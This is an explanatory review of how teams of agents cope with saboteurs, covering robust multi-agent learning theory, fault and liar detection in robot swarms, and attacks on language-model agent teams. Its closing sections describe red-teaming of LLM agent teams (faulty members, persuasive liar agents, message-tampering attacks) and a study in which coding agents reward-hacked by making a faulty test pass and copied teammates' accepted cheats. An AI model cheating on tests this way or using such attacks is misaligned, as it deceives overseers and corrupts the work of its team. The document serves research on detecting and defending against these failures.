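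Suppose a planner gives a parcel to one of two robots and earns 1 if the parcel arrives. The first robot is hijacked, and the second is honest and always delivers, so $v^*$ is 1. If the planner uses the hijacked robot and it delivers 80% of the time, the return regret is 0.2 per episode. The robot could have delivered nothing, so the response gap is 0.8 and the security regret is 1. If the hijacked robot always delivers, the return regret falls to zero, but the security regret is still 1.

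### Two worlds with the same record

In the parcel example, the planner could avoid the danger if it knew which robot was hijacked. Sun and Wang's main negative result shows that knowing the saboteur's identity isn't always enough.

The construction has two members and a single step. The first member is honest and the second is compromised, and the planner may know this. Each member plays 0 or 1. The two possible worlds differ only in which of the honest member's choices is safe.

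| Honest member plays | Saboteur plays 0, either world | Saboteur plays 1, world 0 | Saboteur plays 1, world 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

If the saboteur plays 0 in every episode, the team always earns 1, whatever the honest member does, and the record of plans and rewards is the same in both worlds. However long that record is, no learning method can use it to tell the worlds apart.

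If the honest member plays 0 with probability $p$, its worst-case return is $p$ in world 0 and $1-p$ in world 1. The best possible worst-case return is 1 in both worlds, so the security regret is $1-p$ in world 0 and $p$ in world 1. These add up to 1 in every episode, whatever $p$ is, so after 1,000 episodes the expected security regrets in the two worlds add up to 1,000, and at least one of them is 500 or more. The return regret is zero in every episode.

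A team's good record against a mild saboteur is therefore no guarantee of how it will do against a harsher one. This is true even if the team has correctly identified the saboteur, because it still doesn't know what the saboteur's unused action would do. If the saboteur did its worst, the team could tell which world it was in from a single episode with a reward of 0.

The result assumes that the team learns only from its own plans, rewards and states. Designers with a simulator can make the second member play 1 and see what happens. They can also calculate the worst attack on a fixed policy. *Optimal Attack and Defense for Reinforcement Learning* (McMahan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) shows that this takes only polynomial time. But the answers are reliable only if the simulator is accurate about actions that a working team might never take.

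### What a learner can promise

Sun and Wang also present a learner with a guarantee. It considers many candidate descriptions of the task. Each candidate recommends an action in every state and promises a minimum return from it, but makes no promise about other actions. In each episode, the learner does the following:

1. It predicts the outcomes of the policies it could use.
2. It keeps the candidates whose promises have not conflicted too much with its predictions so far.
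3. It picks a policy at random, with probabilities that balance earning reward against testing the remaining candidates.
4. It uses the observed rewards and states to improve its predictions.

The learner needs no prior probabilities for types of adversary, unlike the *ex interim* equilibrium behind EIR-MAPPO. With $S$ states and $A$ joint actions, its expected security regret is at most

$$114\,H^2S\sqrt{AK\,L} + \mathbb{E}[D_K], \qquad L=\log\!\big(128H^2A(K+1)^2K^4\big).$$

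The first term is the loss from learning. It grows roughly with the square root of the number of episodes, so the loss per episode shrinks towards zero. The second term is the expected response gap, which is unavoidable, as the two-worlds argument shows. If every attack is within $\epsilon$ of the worst possible one, this term is at most $\epsilon K$.

The first term also limits the return regret, whatever the saboteurs do. In the long run, the team's average return therefore can't stay below $v^*$, even if the saboteurs behave well for thousands of episodes and then turn hostile. This guarantee may matter more to an operator than security regret does. But it applies only to the average return, so it would be of little use if one bad episode could destroy the team.

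Larger teams also need many more episodes to learn, because each added agent multiplies the number of joint actions. Five agents with ten actions each have 100,000 joint actions. Compared with one agent with ten actions, the first term is about 100 times larger, and the team needs about 10,000 times as many episodes to reach the same loss per episode, ignoring the logarithm.

The bound also has a large constant. Regret cannot exceed $HK$, so the bound is informative only when it is below $HK$. Even with no response gap, reaching that point takes about 5 million episodes for the two-member team in the two-worlds construction. For five agents with ten actions each, 100 states and 10 steps, it takes about $3.4\times10^{17}$ episodes. The learner may do much better than its bound, but the main paper reports no experiments that would show this.

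It also isn't clear that anyone could run the learner on a large problem. Choosing the policy in step 3 is a hard optimisation problem, and Sun and Wang assume a solver for it without showing that an efficient one exists. They inherit this gap from the framework they build on, in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025). Sun and Wang's own improvement reduces the first term by a factor of $\sqrt{S}$, which is 10 for a task with 100 states.

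### When the adversary is known

The calculations are easier if everyone knows who the adversary is. *Efficiently Computing Nash Equilibria in Adversarial Team Markov Games* (Kalogiannis, Anagnostides and colleagues, 2022) studies a team whose members choose their actions independently against one known opponent. In each round of the method, every member adjusts its policy slightly to improve the team's return, and the adversary switches to its best response. A final calculation finds a policy for the adversary that completes an approximate *Nash equilibrium*, in which no player can gain more than a small amount by changing only its own policy.

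The running time depends on the sum of the players' action counts instead of their product. A team of five members with ten actions each adds 50 to the sum, whereas the product would be 100,000. The published algorithm is still slow, because the number of rounds grows with the eighth power of the number of states and increases 10,000-fold for each extra decimal digit of accuracy. *Learning Equilibria in Adversarial Team Markov Games* (2024) describes a method that needs less information because players learn only from their own rewards.

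Much faster convergence to high accuracy is unlikely. *Algorithms and Complexity for Computing Nash Equilibria in Adversarial Team Games* (Anagnostides, Kalogiannis and colleagues, 2023) showed that finding an equilibrium is as hard as any problem in CLS, a class that researchers don't expect to be solvable in polynomial time. *The Complexity of Symmetric Equilibria in Min-Max Optimization and Team Zero-Sum Games* (2025) shows that this holds even for teams of two facing one adversary.

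A Nash equilibrium can also be a poor result for the team. Suppose two members earn 10 if both play A, 1 if both play B and 0 otherwise, whatever the adversary does. Both playing B is an equilibrium, because neither can gain by switching alone. Finding the best equilibrium for the team is intractable in general, even with three players.

### When the saboteurs are hidden but the game is known

Nika, Nöther and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unknown Corrupted Agents*, study an attacker who can corrupt any group of up to $k$ of the $n$ agents after training. With ten agents and up to two corrupted, there are 56 possible groups, including the empty group. The paper defines an *adversarially robust Nash equilibrium*, which accounts for such attacks, and proves that one always exists. As with any Nash equilibrium, existence alone doesn't guarantee a high return. The paper also proves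 that a method using a model of the task converges to such an equilibrium under standard assumptions. Its practical training method, ART, improved resilience in experiments.

Carminati and colleagues prove a stronger result for teams that can talk in private. For a fixed number of players, they can calculate the team's best guaranteed outcome in polynomial time if the saboteurs are a minority and act as one. They first assume a trusted mediator, to whom honest players report what they know and who tells everyone what to do. Saboteurs can lie to the mediator, but a report that no honest player could have made would expose them. Cryptographic protocols can then replace the mediator if more than half of the players are honest. If more than two thirds are honest, as in the Byzantine generals' bound of $3f+1$, the players don't need a public channel.

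Without private messages, calculating what the team can guarantee becomes NP-hard. The calculation is also hard if the saboteurs can't coordinate, although their lack of coordination can only help the team.

### How far this is from a trained team

StarCraft units act at the same time, without a central planner. A saboteur among them is closer to one that must act without knowing its teammates' actions, provided that they randomise and it can't predict their choices. If they follow a deterministic policy, a saboteur that knows their network weights and can infer what they see can work out their actions in advance.

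Honest members can also guarantee less when they act separately. Suppose two of them must pick the same site, X or Y, while a saboteur who can't see their choices spoils one. A planner choosing for both could toss one coin and succeed half the time. If each member tosses its own coin, they both pick the intact site only a quarter of the time, and no other way of choosing independently guarantees more. They could do as well as the planner with a shared list of random numbers, but only if the saboteur doesn't have the list.

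Sun and Wang's bound also counts every state separately, so 20 yes-or-no facts about the world give about a million states. Neural networks handle that many states by treating similar ones alike, but the proof doesn't cover this. The proof also assumes that the planner sees the full state. With partial views, even planning for two honest members is intractable in general, as Bernstein and colleagues showed. Kazari and Dán define an equilibrium for teams with partial views, but their neural networks only approximate it, so BATPAL's win rates are measured against particular attacks and aren't guarantees.

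## What happens in teams of real robots?

A robot that breaks down completely usually does a swarm little harm. One that stops moving but keeps signalling can hold the others back, and a model based on ten real robots predicts that larger swarms are less reliable for this reason. Defences against robots that send false reports have worked on up to 24 physical machines, even when more than a third of them were sending false reports. The deception was crude, though, and the defence takes at least 15 seconds to record new reports, which is fast enough for surveying a floor but much too slow for a moving car.

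### The belief in safety in numbers

A robot swarm is a group of fairly simple robots without a leader, each of which reacts only to what is near it. Engineers have often assumed that swarms are robust because they have no central part to break and plenty of spare members. For example, if each robot independently fails with probability 0.1 and the swarm works as long as one robot does, a swarm of ten would fail in only one mission out of ten billion.

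Winfield and Nembrini (2005), in *Safety in Numbers*, examined this assumption one fault at a time. Their robots stay together by radio, with each robot regularly broadcasting its identity. If a robot loses contact with a neighbour, and few of its other neighbours can still hear that neighbour, it turns round. The swarm can move to a beacon and surround it, as marine robots might surround an oil spill. Of the 30 combinations of six faults and five group behaviours, Winfield and Nembrini judged that 15 had no effect on the swarm, nine had a minor effect and six had a serious one.

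A complete breakdown was the least serious fault, because the other robots steer round the dead one. A robot with a broken radio wanders off. But a robot whose motors fail while its radio still works remains part of the network, and it anchors the swarm in place because the others keep turning back to avoid losing it. All six serious combinations involved a robot stuck in this way by a fault in its motors or control system.

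Let $p_1$ be the probability that a robot becomes an anchor and $p_6$ the probability that it fails completely. Winfield and Nembrini modelled the reliability of a swarm of $N$ robots as

$$R = (1-p_1)^N - p_6^N .$$

The first term is the probability that no robot becomes an anchor, and the second subtracts the probability that every robot is dead. With $p_1 = 0.001$ and $p_6 = 0.1$, reliability peaks at 99.6% with three robots and falls to 90.5% with 100. The model underestimates reliability by ignoring that a swarm in simulation could sometimes pull free of an anchor. It also counts a swarm with only one working robot as reliable, even though one robot can't surround a beacon. Winfield and Nembrini still concluded that swarms deserve to be called robust, but that designers must deal with partial failures.

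### Ten robots and a dead motor

In *On Fault Tolerance and Scalability of Swarm Robotic Systems*, Bjerknes and Winfield measured the anchoring effect on ten e-pucks, small wheeled robots of the kind used in the minority-influence attack. The robots moved as a group towards an infrared beacon. A robot that had not come close to another for 2.5 seconds turned towards the centre of the group, which it located from the other robots' infrared flashes. A robot whose motors had failed kept flashing, so it kept attracting its neighbours.

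The table shows how long the rest of the swarm took to get clear of the failed robots, averaged over ten runs. The baseline is the time the swarm would need if the failed robots didn't slow it down.

| Failure | Mean time to get clear |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 328 s |
| One robot completely dead | 387 s |
| Two robots completely dead | 453 s |
| One robot with dead motors only | 879 s |
| Two robots with dead motors only | 1,279 s, but the swarm reached the beacon in only 6 of 10 runs |

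Even in the successful runs with two dead-motor robots, up to three healthy robots stayed behind with them.

To work out what this means for larger swarms, Bjerknes and Winfield used a standard engineering model in which a system works if at least $k$ of its $N$ parts do. If robots fail independently and run for an average time $M$ before failing, the reliability at time $t$ is

$$R(t) = \sum_{i=k}^{N} \binom{N}{i}\, q^i (1-q)^{N-i}, \qquad q = e^{-t/M}.$$

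They took $M$ to be eight hours, a figure from a two-year record of 13 robots made by three manufacturers. They estimated from their own trials that a swarm can recover if at most 10% of its robots have failed.

A larger swarm also takes longer to get clear of a failed robot. Its diameter is proportional to $\sqrt{N}$ and its speed to $1/\sqrt{N}$, so the time is proportional to $N$. Ten robots take 879 seconds, or about 88 seconds per robot. A larger swarm also has more robots that can fail. The table applies the model to four swarm sizes.

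| Robots | Time to get clear | Failures expected in that time | Failures tolerated | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 15 min | 0.3 | 1 | 97% |
| 20 | 29 min | 1.2 | 2 | 89% |
| 40 | 59 min | 4.6 | 4 | 51% |
| 100 | 147 min | 26 | 10 | almost 0% |

More reliable robots help a lot. A swarm of 70 robots that run for an average of 24 hours before failing is about as reliable as a swarm of 20 that run for an average of eight.

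The exact numbers are uncertain because the 10% rule comes from a single swarm size and the model treats every breakdown as the worst kind, although many real ones would shut a robot down completely and leave it nearly harmless. But the trend doesn't depend on them. If failures become more frequent and repair takes longer as a swarm grows, failures will eventually outpace repairs. This argument applies to tasks that need several robots to interact, since a failed robot matters much less when each one can do the job alone.

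### Detecting a faulty neighbour

Both studies recommended something like an immune system, in which healthy robots recognise faulty ones and stop responding to them. In *Generic, scalable and decentralized fault detection for robot swarms*, Tarapore, Christensen and Timmis (2017) had robots look for rare behaviour rather than rely on a list of known faults, because robots can fail in ways that nobody anticipated.

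Each robot describes every neighbour by six yes-or-no features:

- whether it has other robots within 15 cm, and between 15 and 30 cm;
- whether it is moving, and whether it changes direction as it moves;
- whether it changes direction when other robots are near, and when none are.

Each robot describes its neighbours' behaviour by a set of features, which gives 64 possible patterns. Neighbours compare their descriptions and take a majority vote on each feature. Every robot then runs a small simulation of two kinds of immune cell, one that attacks a pattern and one that suppresses the attack. The attacking cells win only when the pattern is rare. After nine seconds of observation, the robots spend one second voting on which neighbours are abnormal. They learn what is normal while they work, so the definition changes when the swarm takes up a new task.

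Tarapore and colleagues tested whether a swarm could identify a faulty member, using 20 simulated e-puck robots, one of which had a fault in its motors or sensors. When the swarm was gathering, spreading out, flocking or heading for a landmark, it identified the faulty robot about 89% of the time for five of the seven faults. It did so 55% of the time when the robot's proximity sensors always read zero, and 32% of the time when the sensor that locates other robots had errors. Many of these misses did no harm. For instance, robots that were spreading out didn't use the locating sensor, and robots in a flock moved out of the way of one that couldn't detect them. With no fault present, the swarm treated its members as normal 97–99% of the time.

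*Fault Detection in a Swarm of Physical Robots* (Tarapore, Timmis and Christensen, 2019) reported that the approach also worked reliably on seven real robots in three tasks, including when the swarm changed its behaviour during operation.

The method was not designed for hostile robots. Three of the six features depend on how sharply the observed robot is turning, which that robot measures and reports itself, so a hijacked robot could report whatever makes it look normal.

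The method also works only if most of the swarm is healthy. That is a reasonable assumption for sudden faults but not for wear, because dust builds up on all the robots at once. O'Keeffe (2025), in *Detecting and diagnosing faults in autonomous robot swarms*, simulated up to 20 robots whose motors and sensors all deteriorated gradually at different rates. Each robot stores short recordings of behaviour and compares them with what it and its neighbours have done recently. It can also keep recordings of known faults, so it doesn't have to rely only on the majority's behaviour. The aim is to send a robot for maintenance while it can still drive there. Foraging swarms with this system kept on average 70–97% of the performance they would have had without wear, and in most of the cases tested no robot broke down in the field.

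### Paying to report

A lying robot can move normally, so watching it may not reveal the lie. *Robot swarms neutralize harmful Byzantine robots using a blockchain-based token economy* (Strobel, Pacheco and Dorigo, 2023) studies liars in a simple survey task. Robots drive at random over a floor of black and white tiles and have to agree on the percentage that is white, which was 25% in every experiment. A liar always reports 0%. An honest robot would also report 0% if it got stuck on a black tile with its wheels spinning.

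The robots keep their reports in a *blockchain*, a shared record of which every robot stores a copy. They add signed reports in batches called blocks. No robot may sign two blocks in quick succession, so a minority can't take over the record. The record also contains a *smart contract*, a program that every robot runs on the same data with the same result. The contract makes lying expensive:

1. Each robot receives some tokens at the start and more at longer and longer intervals.
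2. A robot pays 40 tokens to submit an estimate.
3. When as many estimates have arrived as there are robots, the contract discards those too far from the swarm's current estimate and averages the rest. It keeps every estimate in the opening round.
4. Robots whose estimates it accepted get their 40 tokens back, plus an equal share of the tokens that the others lost.

If the contract rejects three of 16 estimates, the other 13 robots share 120 tokens, or about nine each. Liars soon run out of tokens and can then report only when the next free payment arrives. The system can also be unfair to honest robots. In one run, two of them submitted poor estimates before they had seen much of the floor and earned noticeably less than the others from then on.

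With nine liars among 24 robots, simply averaging one report from each robot would give 15.6%, an error of 9.4 percentage points. The contract kept the median error below 2.2 points on physical robots and in simulation. In simulation, it worked about as well when the liars reported random values. Liars slowed the swarm down because fewer usable reports arrived. In simulated swarms of up to 120 robots, a quarter of them liars, the median error stayed below three points.

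Strobel and colleagues give the rejection limit as 20 percentage points, but this doesn't fit their results. With nine liars, the opening estimate would be about 15.6%, so reports of 0% would fall within the limit and the contract would keep accepting them. *Self-governed access control in open robot swarms using a blockchain-based DAO* (Zakir, Pacheco and colleagues, 2026), a later paper from the same laboratory, gives the limit as 10 points. At that limit, the contract rejects reports of 0% and only just accepts honest reports of 25%. If more than 40% of the robots lied, the opening estimate would be so low that the contract would reject honest reports as well.

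### A guarantee for up to one third

The tile experiments offered no formal guarantee, and a coordinated group might have found a way to profit from the rules. *Swarm Oracle* (Pacheco, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) used a voting rule with a proven limit. Twelve physical robots with cheap cameras had to agree on the colour of a landmark labelled "valuable", with two other landmarks as distractions.

Each report includes a colour reading, a vote on whether the landmark is valuable, and a deposit of a fixed fraction of the robot's tokens. The contract groups similar readings into proposals. It decides on a proposal once the deposits behind it reach two thirds of what all the robots could deposit, and the vote backed by the majority of those deposits wins. If the threshold were higher, attackers with less than a third of the tokens could block every decision by not voting. If it were lower, they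 could supply more than half of the deposits needed and force a false decision. A threshold of two thirds prevents both as long as attackers hold no more than a third of the tokens, much as in the Byzantine generals problem.

Pacheco and colleagues ran 200 trials on the real robots, with up to four attackers that all used the same strategy. The attackers voted for the wrong landmarks, refused to vote, did both, or physically blocked the other robots' cameras and shone blue lights. The swarm rejected every proposal that came from an attacker's readings. It also rejected two proposals based on honest robots' noisy readings of the right landmark.

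In longer simulations, the attackers lost influence over time because the contract gave their deposits to the robots that voted with the majority. It also issued new tokens to those robots, so a robot that abstained held a shrinking share of the total. Without the new tokens, robots that broke down or refused to vote would keep their share and make later decisions harder to reach.

### Liars that know the limit

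The contract's rules are public, so a liar can read the limit and stay just inside it. Zakir and colleagues simulated liars that always report nine points below the swarm's current estimate, with a little noise so the reports aren't identical. The contract accepts and even rewards these reports.

A simple calculation shows how much harm this can do. If a fraction $f$ of the reports come from such liars and the honest ones average 25%, the estimate settles at

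$$m = 25 - \frac{9f}{1-f}.$$

With a quarter of the robots lying, the estimate is 22%. With nine liars out of 24, it is 19.6%, an error more than twice as large as the one Strobel and colleagues measured with crude liars. Once more than about 53% of the robots are lying, the estimate is so low that the contract starts to reject honest reports.

Strobel and colleagues had foreseen this attack and suggested a defense, which they did not test. Each robot would first submit a code that committed it to an estimate without revealing the estimate. The robots would reveal their estimates only after enough codes had arrived, so a dishonest robot couldn't adjust its report based on the others'.

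In a swarm with fixed membership, liars may never reach 53%. Zakir and colleagues studied *open* swarms, where new robots, perhaps from several owners, can join while the swarm is working. Their robots vote to expel members instead of relying on a public limit. Each robot lists its suspects using a method it keeps private, and any robot on at least half of the lists has to leave. Liars also vote, and they name the honest robots with the most accurate estimates.

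Newcomers can't vote until they have contributed a set number of acceptable estimates. In simulation, a probation of ten estimates led to fewer wrongful expulsions and smaller errors than a probation of one. Liars that stayed close to the swarm's estimate were harder to remove, and in one experiment they still made up about a third of the swarm. Honest robots were easy to mistake for liars because the white tiles lay in clusters, so robots in different places got very different results. New liars kept joining in two of the three experiments, and in one of these each newcomer had a 50% chance of being a liar. The longer probation reduced errors most clearly when the swarm started out healthy and the newcomers threatened to take it over. No new liars joined in the last 15 minutes of each run, so the final results count only liars that the swarm had at least 15 minutes to remove.

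### One robot with many names

In a *Sybil attack*, one robot pretends to be several, which gives it extra votes when the team decides by voting. If ten honest robots decide by majority, an intruder with 11 false identities can outvote them. Signatures don't prevent this, because the intruder can sign correctly for every identity it has created.

In Strobel and colleagues' experiments, the list of members was fixed before the start, so a robot couldn't add identities. Swarms that accept new members need another protection. Zakir and colleagues admit new robots only when the swarm expels one, which limits how fast false identities can enter. Probation makes an attack harder still, since every identity has to earn its vote. An attacker could still behave well with several identities until they all have votes.

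Robots can use radio signals to check whether one robot is posing as several. Messages from ten real robots arrive from different directions and bounce off different surfaces on the way, while messages that one robot sends under ten names all follow the same paths. A receiver that can measure the direction of incoming signals can therefore treat names with nearly identical signals as one sender, or give them less weight. However, two honest robots standing side by side may be mistaken for one sender, and the check wouldn't expose an attacker that controls ten actual robots.

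### Computing, bandwidth and delay

The blockchain puts a modest load on even a cheap robot. Strobel and colleagues found that running it on a robot with a 1 GHz processor and 512 MB of memory raised average processor use from 5.3% to 31.3%. Memory use rose from 24.7% to 40.5% after an hour, and levelled off at about 45% in longer simulations. In a simulated swarm of 120, each robot sent about 2 KB of data per second, less than 1% of its Wi-Fi capacity, and the record grew to 74 MB in ten hours.

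Delay is the larger drawback. New blocks are at least 15 seconds apart, and the robots could exchange data only within about 10 cm of each other. In the sparsest test, with eight robots on 3.6 square metres, each robot was in contact with 0.24 others on average, so it was alone most of the time. The swarm still reached agreement, but more slowly than larger swarms on the same floor. Strobel and colleagues suggest leaving urgent decisions to the individual robots and using the blockchain only for decisions that can wait.

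The defences differ in how much testing they have had on hardware.

| Work | Defence | On physical robots | In simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tarapore and colleagues, 2017 | Detecting rare behaviour | None | 20 robots |
| Tarapore and colleagues, 2019 | The same approach | 7 robots | – |
| O'Keeffe | Detecting gradual wear | None | Up to 20 robots |
| Strobel and colleagues | Token economy | Up to 24 robots | Up to 120 robots |
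| Pacheco and colleagues | Two-thirds vote | 12 robots, 200 trials | 400 longer trials |
| Zakir and colleagues | Expulsion by vote | Demonstrations | Main experiments |

### Cars that share what they see

A car travelling at 50 km/h covers about 208 metres in 15 seconds, so cars that share sensor data can't wait for a new block before they react. Sharing lets a car detect things it can't see itself, such as a cyclist hidden behind a lorry. A car can send its raw sensor readings, a list of the objects it has detected, or the intermediate numbers its neural network computes while analysing the scene. The intermediate numbers usually take less bandwidth than raw readings, but people can't read them, so they are as hard to check as a learned code. A hijacked car could alter them so that the receiving car's network misses a real vehicle or detects one that isn't there.

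The receiving car can check a sender by analysing the scene with and without that sender's data. If the results differ in an area that the receiver or several other cars can see well, the sender is suspect. Checking ten senders one at a time takes 11 analyses instead of one, and all of them must finish before the car needs to brake. Like voting over messages, the check fails when only one car can see a cyclist. The receiving car then risks hitting the cyclist if it ignores a true report, and could be hit from behind if it brakes hard for a false one.

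## Do teams of language-model agents fail in the same way?

Teams of language-model agents fail in partly the same way. One faulty member can worsen a whole team's performance, and the damage again depends on its role and on whether anyone else does the same job. But honest members can also pick up bad behaviour from a compromised one and become compromised themselves, which can't happen in a StarCraft team whose policies stay fixed. Copies of one model also tend to make the same mistakes, so a majority of them offers less protection than it seems to. Results differ widely between models, and one recent model never copied a teammate's cheating.

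### Teams that work in plain language

A language-model agent is a language model that can use tools, such as a code editor, and works towards a goal over many steps. Agents in a team send each other text, edit shared files and check each other's work. A small team might have a planner, a programmer and a tester, while some experiments now use hundreds of agents. *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), from Claude's developer Anthropic, describes a team of 45 agents, each with its own virtual computer, that searched 15 software projects for security flaws. The agents talked on a shared forum and reviewed each other's findings, and a separate agent made the final decisions. The team found 266 flaws, and its members built their own tools and began to specialise.

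Language-model agents can send each other any text, including instructions, which the receiver may follow. In CommNet, by contrast, messages are lists of numbers that only teammates trained together can interpret. Developers seldom train language-model agents together, so an attacker has no learned code to exploit, but the agents also haven't learned what to expect from each other.

Most of the older guarantees assume a fixed limit on the number of compromised members. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) argues that this limit may not hold for teams of language-model agents, because harmful text can spread between members while the team works. The survey also objects that the classic theory assumes deterministic agents, which is only partly right because the theory allows a Byzantine member to do anything. But the theory does require honest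 members to follow the protocol, and a language model may fail to do so even when nobody has attacked it.

### Copies that fail together

If each of five members is wrong 20% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority vote is wrong about 6% of the time. If all five always make the same mistakes, the error rate stays at 20%.

Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, measured where real models fall between these extremes. They collected 174,384 votes from 28 models on four tasks, such as deciding whether a program was correct. In the simplest version of their theory, each member's judgement of a case is partly its own and partly shared, with a correlation $\rho$ between any two members. If each member is right with probability $p$, the error rate of a majority vote approaches

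$$\Phi\!\left(-\frac{\Phi^{-1}(p)}{\sqrt{\rho}}\right)$$

as the committee grows, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The average correlation between open-weight models from different families was about 0.6. At that level, members that are right 80% of the time have a limit of 14%, so even an endless supply of them would reduce the error only from 20% to 14%. Repeated answers from one model were almost identical, with a median correlation of 1.00, and a vote among three of them brought next to no improvement.

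Teams of more accurate models still make shared errors. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), 71 models answered multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. The overlap was larger for more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. Shared errors can make a majority vote less accurate than the best single model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of questions correctly, while the best single model answered 90.5% correctly. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of the questions.

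Another way to express the loss is to count how many independent votes the correlated ones are equivalent to. *Model Capability Dominates* (2026) calculates this number as $N/(1+(N-1)\rho)$, where $\rho$ is now the average correlation between the errors themselves. At a correlation of 0.3, eight attempts are equivalent to 2.6 independent votes, and adding more attempts can never raise that number above 3.3.

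These measurements cover mistakes made without an attacker. They make it likely that an input that misleads one copy of a model will also mislead the others. If so, a single attack could compromise five members as easily as one.

### A faulty member in a chain, a group or a hierarchy

*On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024; presented at a conference in 2025) reports the experiment most like those on StarCraft teams. The researchers made one member faulty in each of six existing systems. One method rewrote the member's instructions so that it made errors that were hard to notice. The other altered its messages, by default putting errors into a fifth of the lines. The systems ran on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, which newer models have long since surpassed. The table gives the average loss on a scale from 0 to 100.

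| Structure | Who talks to whom | Loss with one faulty member |
|---|---|---|
| Chain | Each member passes its work to the next | 23.7 |
| Flat group | Members talk back and forth as equals | 10.5 |
| Hierarchy | A higher-level member judges the work of others | 5.5 |

The ranking was the same for both models and both methods. The exact figures are less certain, because the paper's conclusion gives the hierarchies' losses as 12.1% and 9.2%. The comparison also covers only two systems per structure, and one of the chains and one of the flat groups worked only on programming, where scores fell most. The average drop was 22.6 for programming and 4.7 for translation.

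Huang and colleagues attribute the hierarchies' advantage to the member at the top, which sees several answers to the same question. This redundancy, which also makes unreliable computers manageable, is missing from a chain with one programmer. In both systems where the researchers compared roles, a faulty member that assigned work did more damage than one that carried it out.

Obvious errors in a message sometimes helped, because other members asked for a correction that removed older mistakes as well. The harmful errors were the ones that looked plausible. In all six systems, members could overlook a bug if a comment beside it marked it as already fixed.

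### Persuasive liars and altered messages

*MultiAgent Collaboration Attack* (Amayuelas, Yang and colleagues, 2024) studied debates in which three agents answered a question, read each other's answers over three rounds and then voted. One agent argued for a wrong answer throughout. Between the first round and the last, the accuracy of GPT-3.5 teams fell by 20 to 30 percentage points on four sets of questions. GPT-4o teams lost at most 6 points and gained accuracy on two sets. Adding agents or rounds made little difference.

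GPT-4o's result may reflect the liar's weak arguments as much as its listeners' resistance, because the debates appear to have used one model for all three roles. A model that is hard to persuade might also argue badly for a falsehood. When the liar wrote several arguments and used the most convincing one, GPT-4o teams went from a gain of 2.6 points on one set to a loss of 5, so their earlier resistance was partly due to a weak attack.

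An attacker doesn't need to control a member if it can alter the messages that member receives. *Red-Teaming LLM Multi-Agent Systems via Communication Attacks* (He, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tested this on small teams running on GPT-4o. The attacker tried to make the team produce a chosen behaviour or refuse to work, and succeeded more than 40% of the time in every setting and more than 70% in most. Team structure mattered on biology questions, where the attack succeeded 93% of the time against one set of teams arranged in chains and 41% against the corresponding teams arranged in trees. It mattered much less in programming, where the attacker could add unwanted code without breaking the part that solved the task. Signed messages would stop this attacker, because it alters messages as they pass between members.

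Newer models are better at noticing a liar without being warned. In one of Anthropic's 2026 experiments, an agent chose routes using reports from four scouts, one of which lied at a fixed rate. The reports overlapped, so the agent could find contradictions by comparing them. At higher rates of lying, accuracy fell to 62% for the weakest models tested but stayed near 85% for Mythos 5.

A companion experiment measured the opposite mistake. Four agents had to choose between two options, and the facts they all knew favoured the wrong one. Only one member knew each deciding fact. A single agent with all the facts was almost always right, but groups of Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time and groups of the other models 17–36%. Voting over messages, as in AME, has the same weakness. Anthropic points out that making agents generally more sceptical would help with the scouts but hurt in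 this experiment.

### How cheating spread among coding agents

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, November 2026) is the largest study of how bad behaviour spreads in teams of language-model agents. It reports 17 preregistered experiments with six commercial models and 20,111 agents. Reward hacking means earning a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading.

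Each agent received a programming problem and a set of tests, one of which expected a wrong answer, so correct code failed it. The instructions forbade writing code for particular test inputs and told agents to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. An agent cheated if it made the faulty test pass anyway.

Only 7% of agents cheated when working alone. Vaid then put agents in teams of 4 and 16 with a shared record of earlier submissions, each marked as accepted if it passed the tests. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat in the record, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

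That contrast probably overstates the effect of seeing a cheat. Teams weren't randomly assigned to see one, and those where no one cheated at first may have had problems that were harder to cheat on. A third of the agents also cheated in the first round, when the record was still empty. Vaid traced this to a sentence in the team instructions stating that code passing the visible tests is accepted. When agents working alone were given that sentence, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team members who had an empty record and weren't given it.

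The experiments in which Vaid planted the cheats are better evidence. This table shows how many agents cheated, by the number of accepted cheats in the record.

| Model | None | One | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.6-luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| gpt-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| gpt-5.6-terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. About four fifths of the agents in the study ran on gpt-5.6-luna, so most of the other findings are about that model.

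Rejecting a cheat reduced copying but did not stop it. When an added line said that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheater, copying fell from 96% to 68%. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them cheated. Vaid considers two explanations. Agents may treat the "accepted" label as permission, which fits the large effect of changing only the label. The cheat also shows agents how to pass a test that every correct solution fails, which would explain why they copied rejected cheats too.

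The habit of cheating carried over to a new problem with an empty record. After seeing an accepted cheat, 70% of agents cheated again in the same conversation, compared with 32% of agents whose first record had been empty. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were closer, at 39% and 32%. The models' weights never changed, so most of the habit was in the conversation, and clearing the conversation would remove most of it.

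Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which every agent saw the latest code of six neighbours, with no labels. One planted agent cheated in every round and 64 planted agents were always honest. Among the other agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of those without one. Where the planted honest agents kept silent, the share of agents that cheated rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. However, cheating spread on only one of the two problems. On the other, which accounts for a third of the agents in this experiment, none of the agents cheated apart from the planted one. A single bad member can evidently start cheating that spreads through a large team, but whether it does depends heavily on the task.

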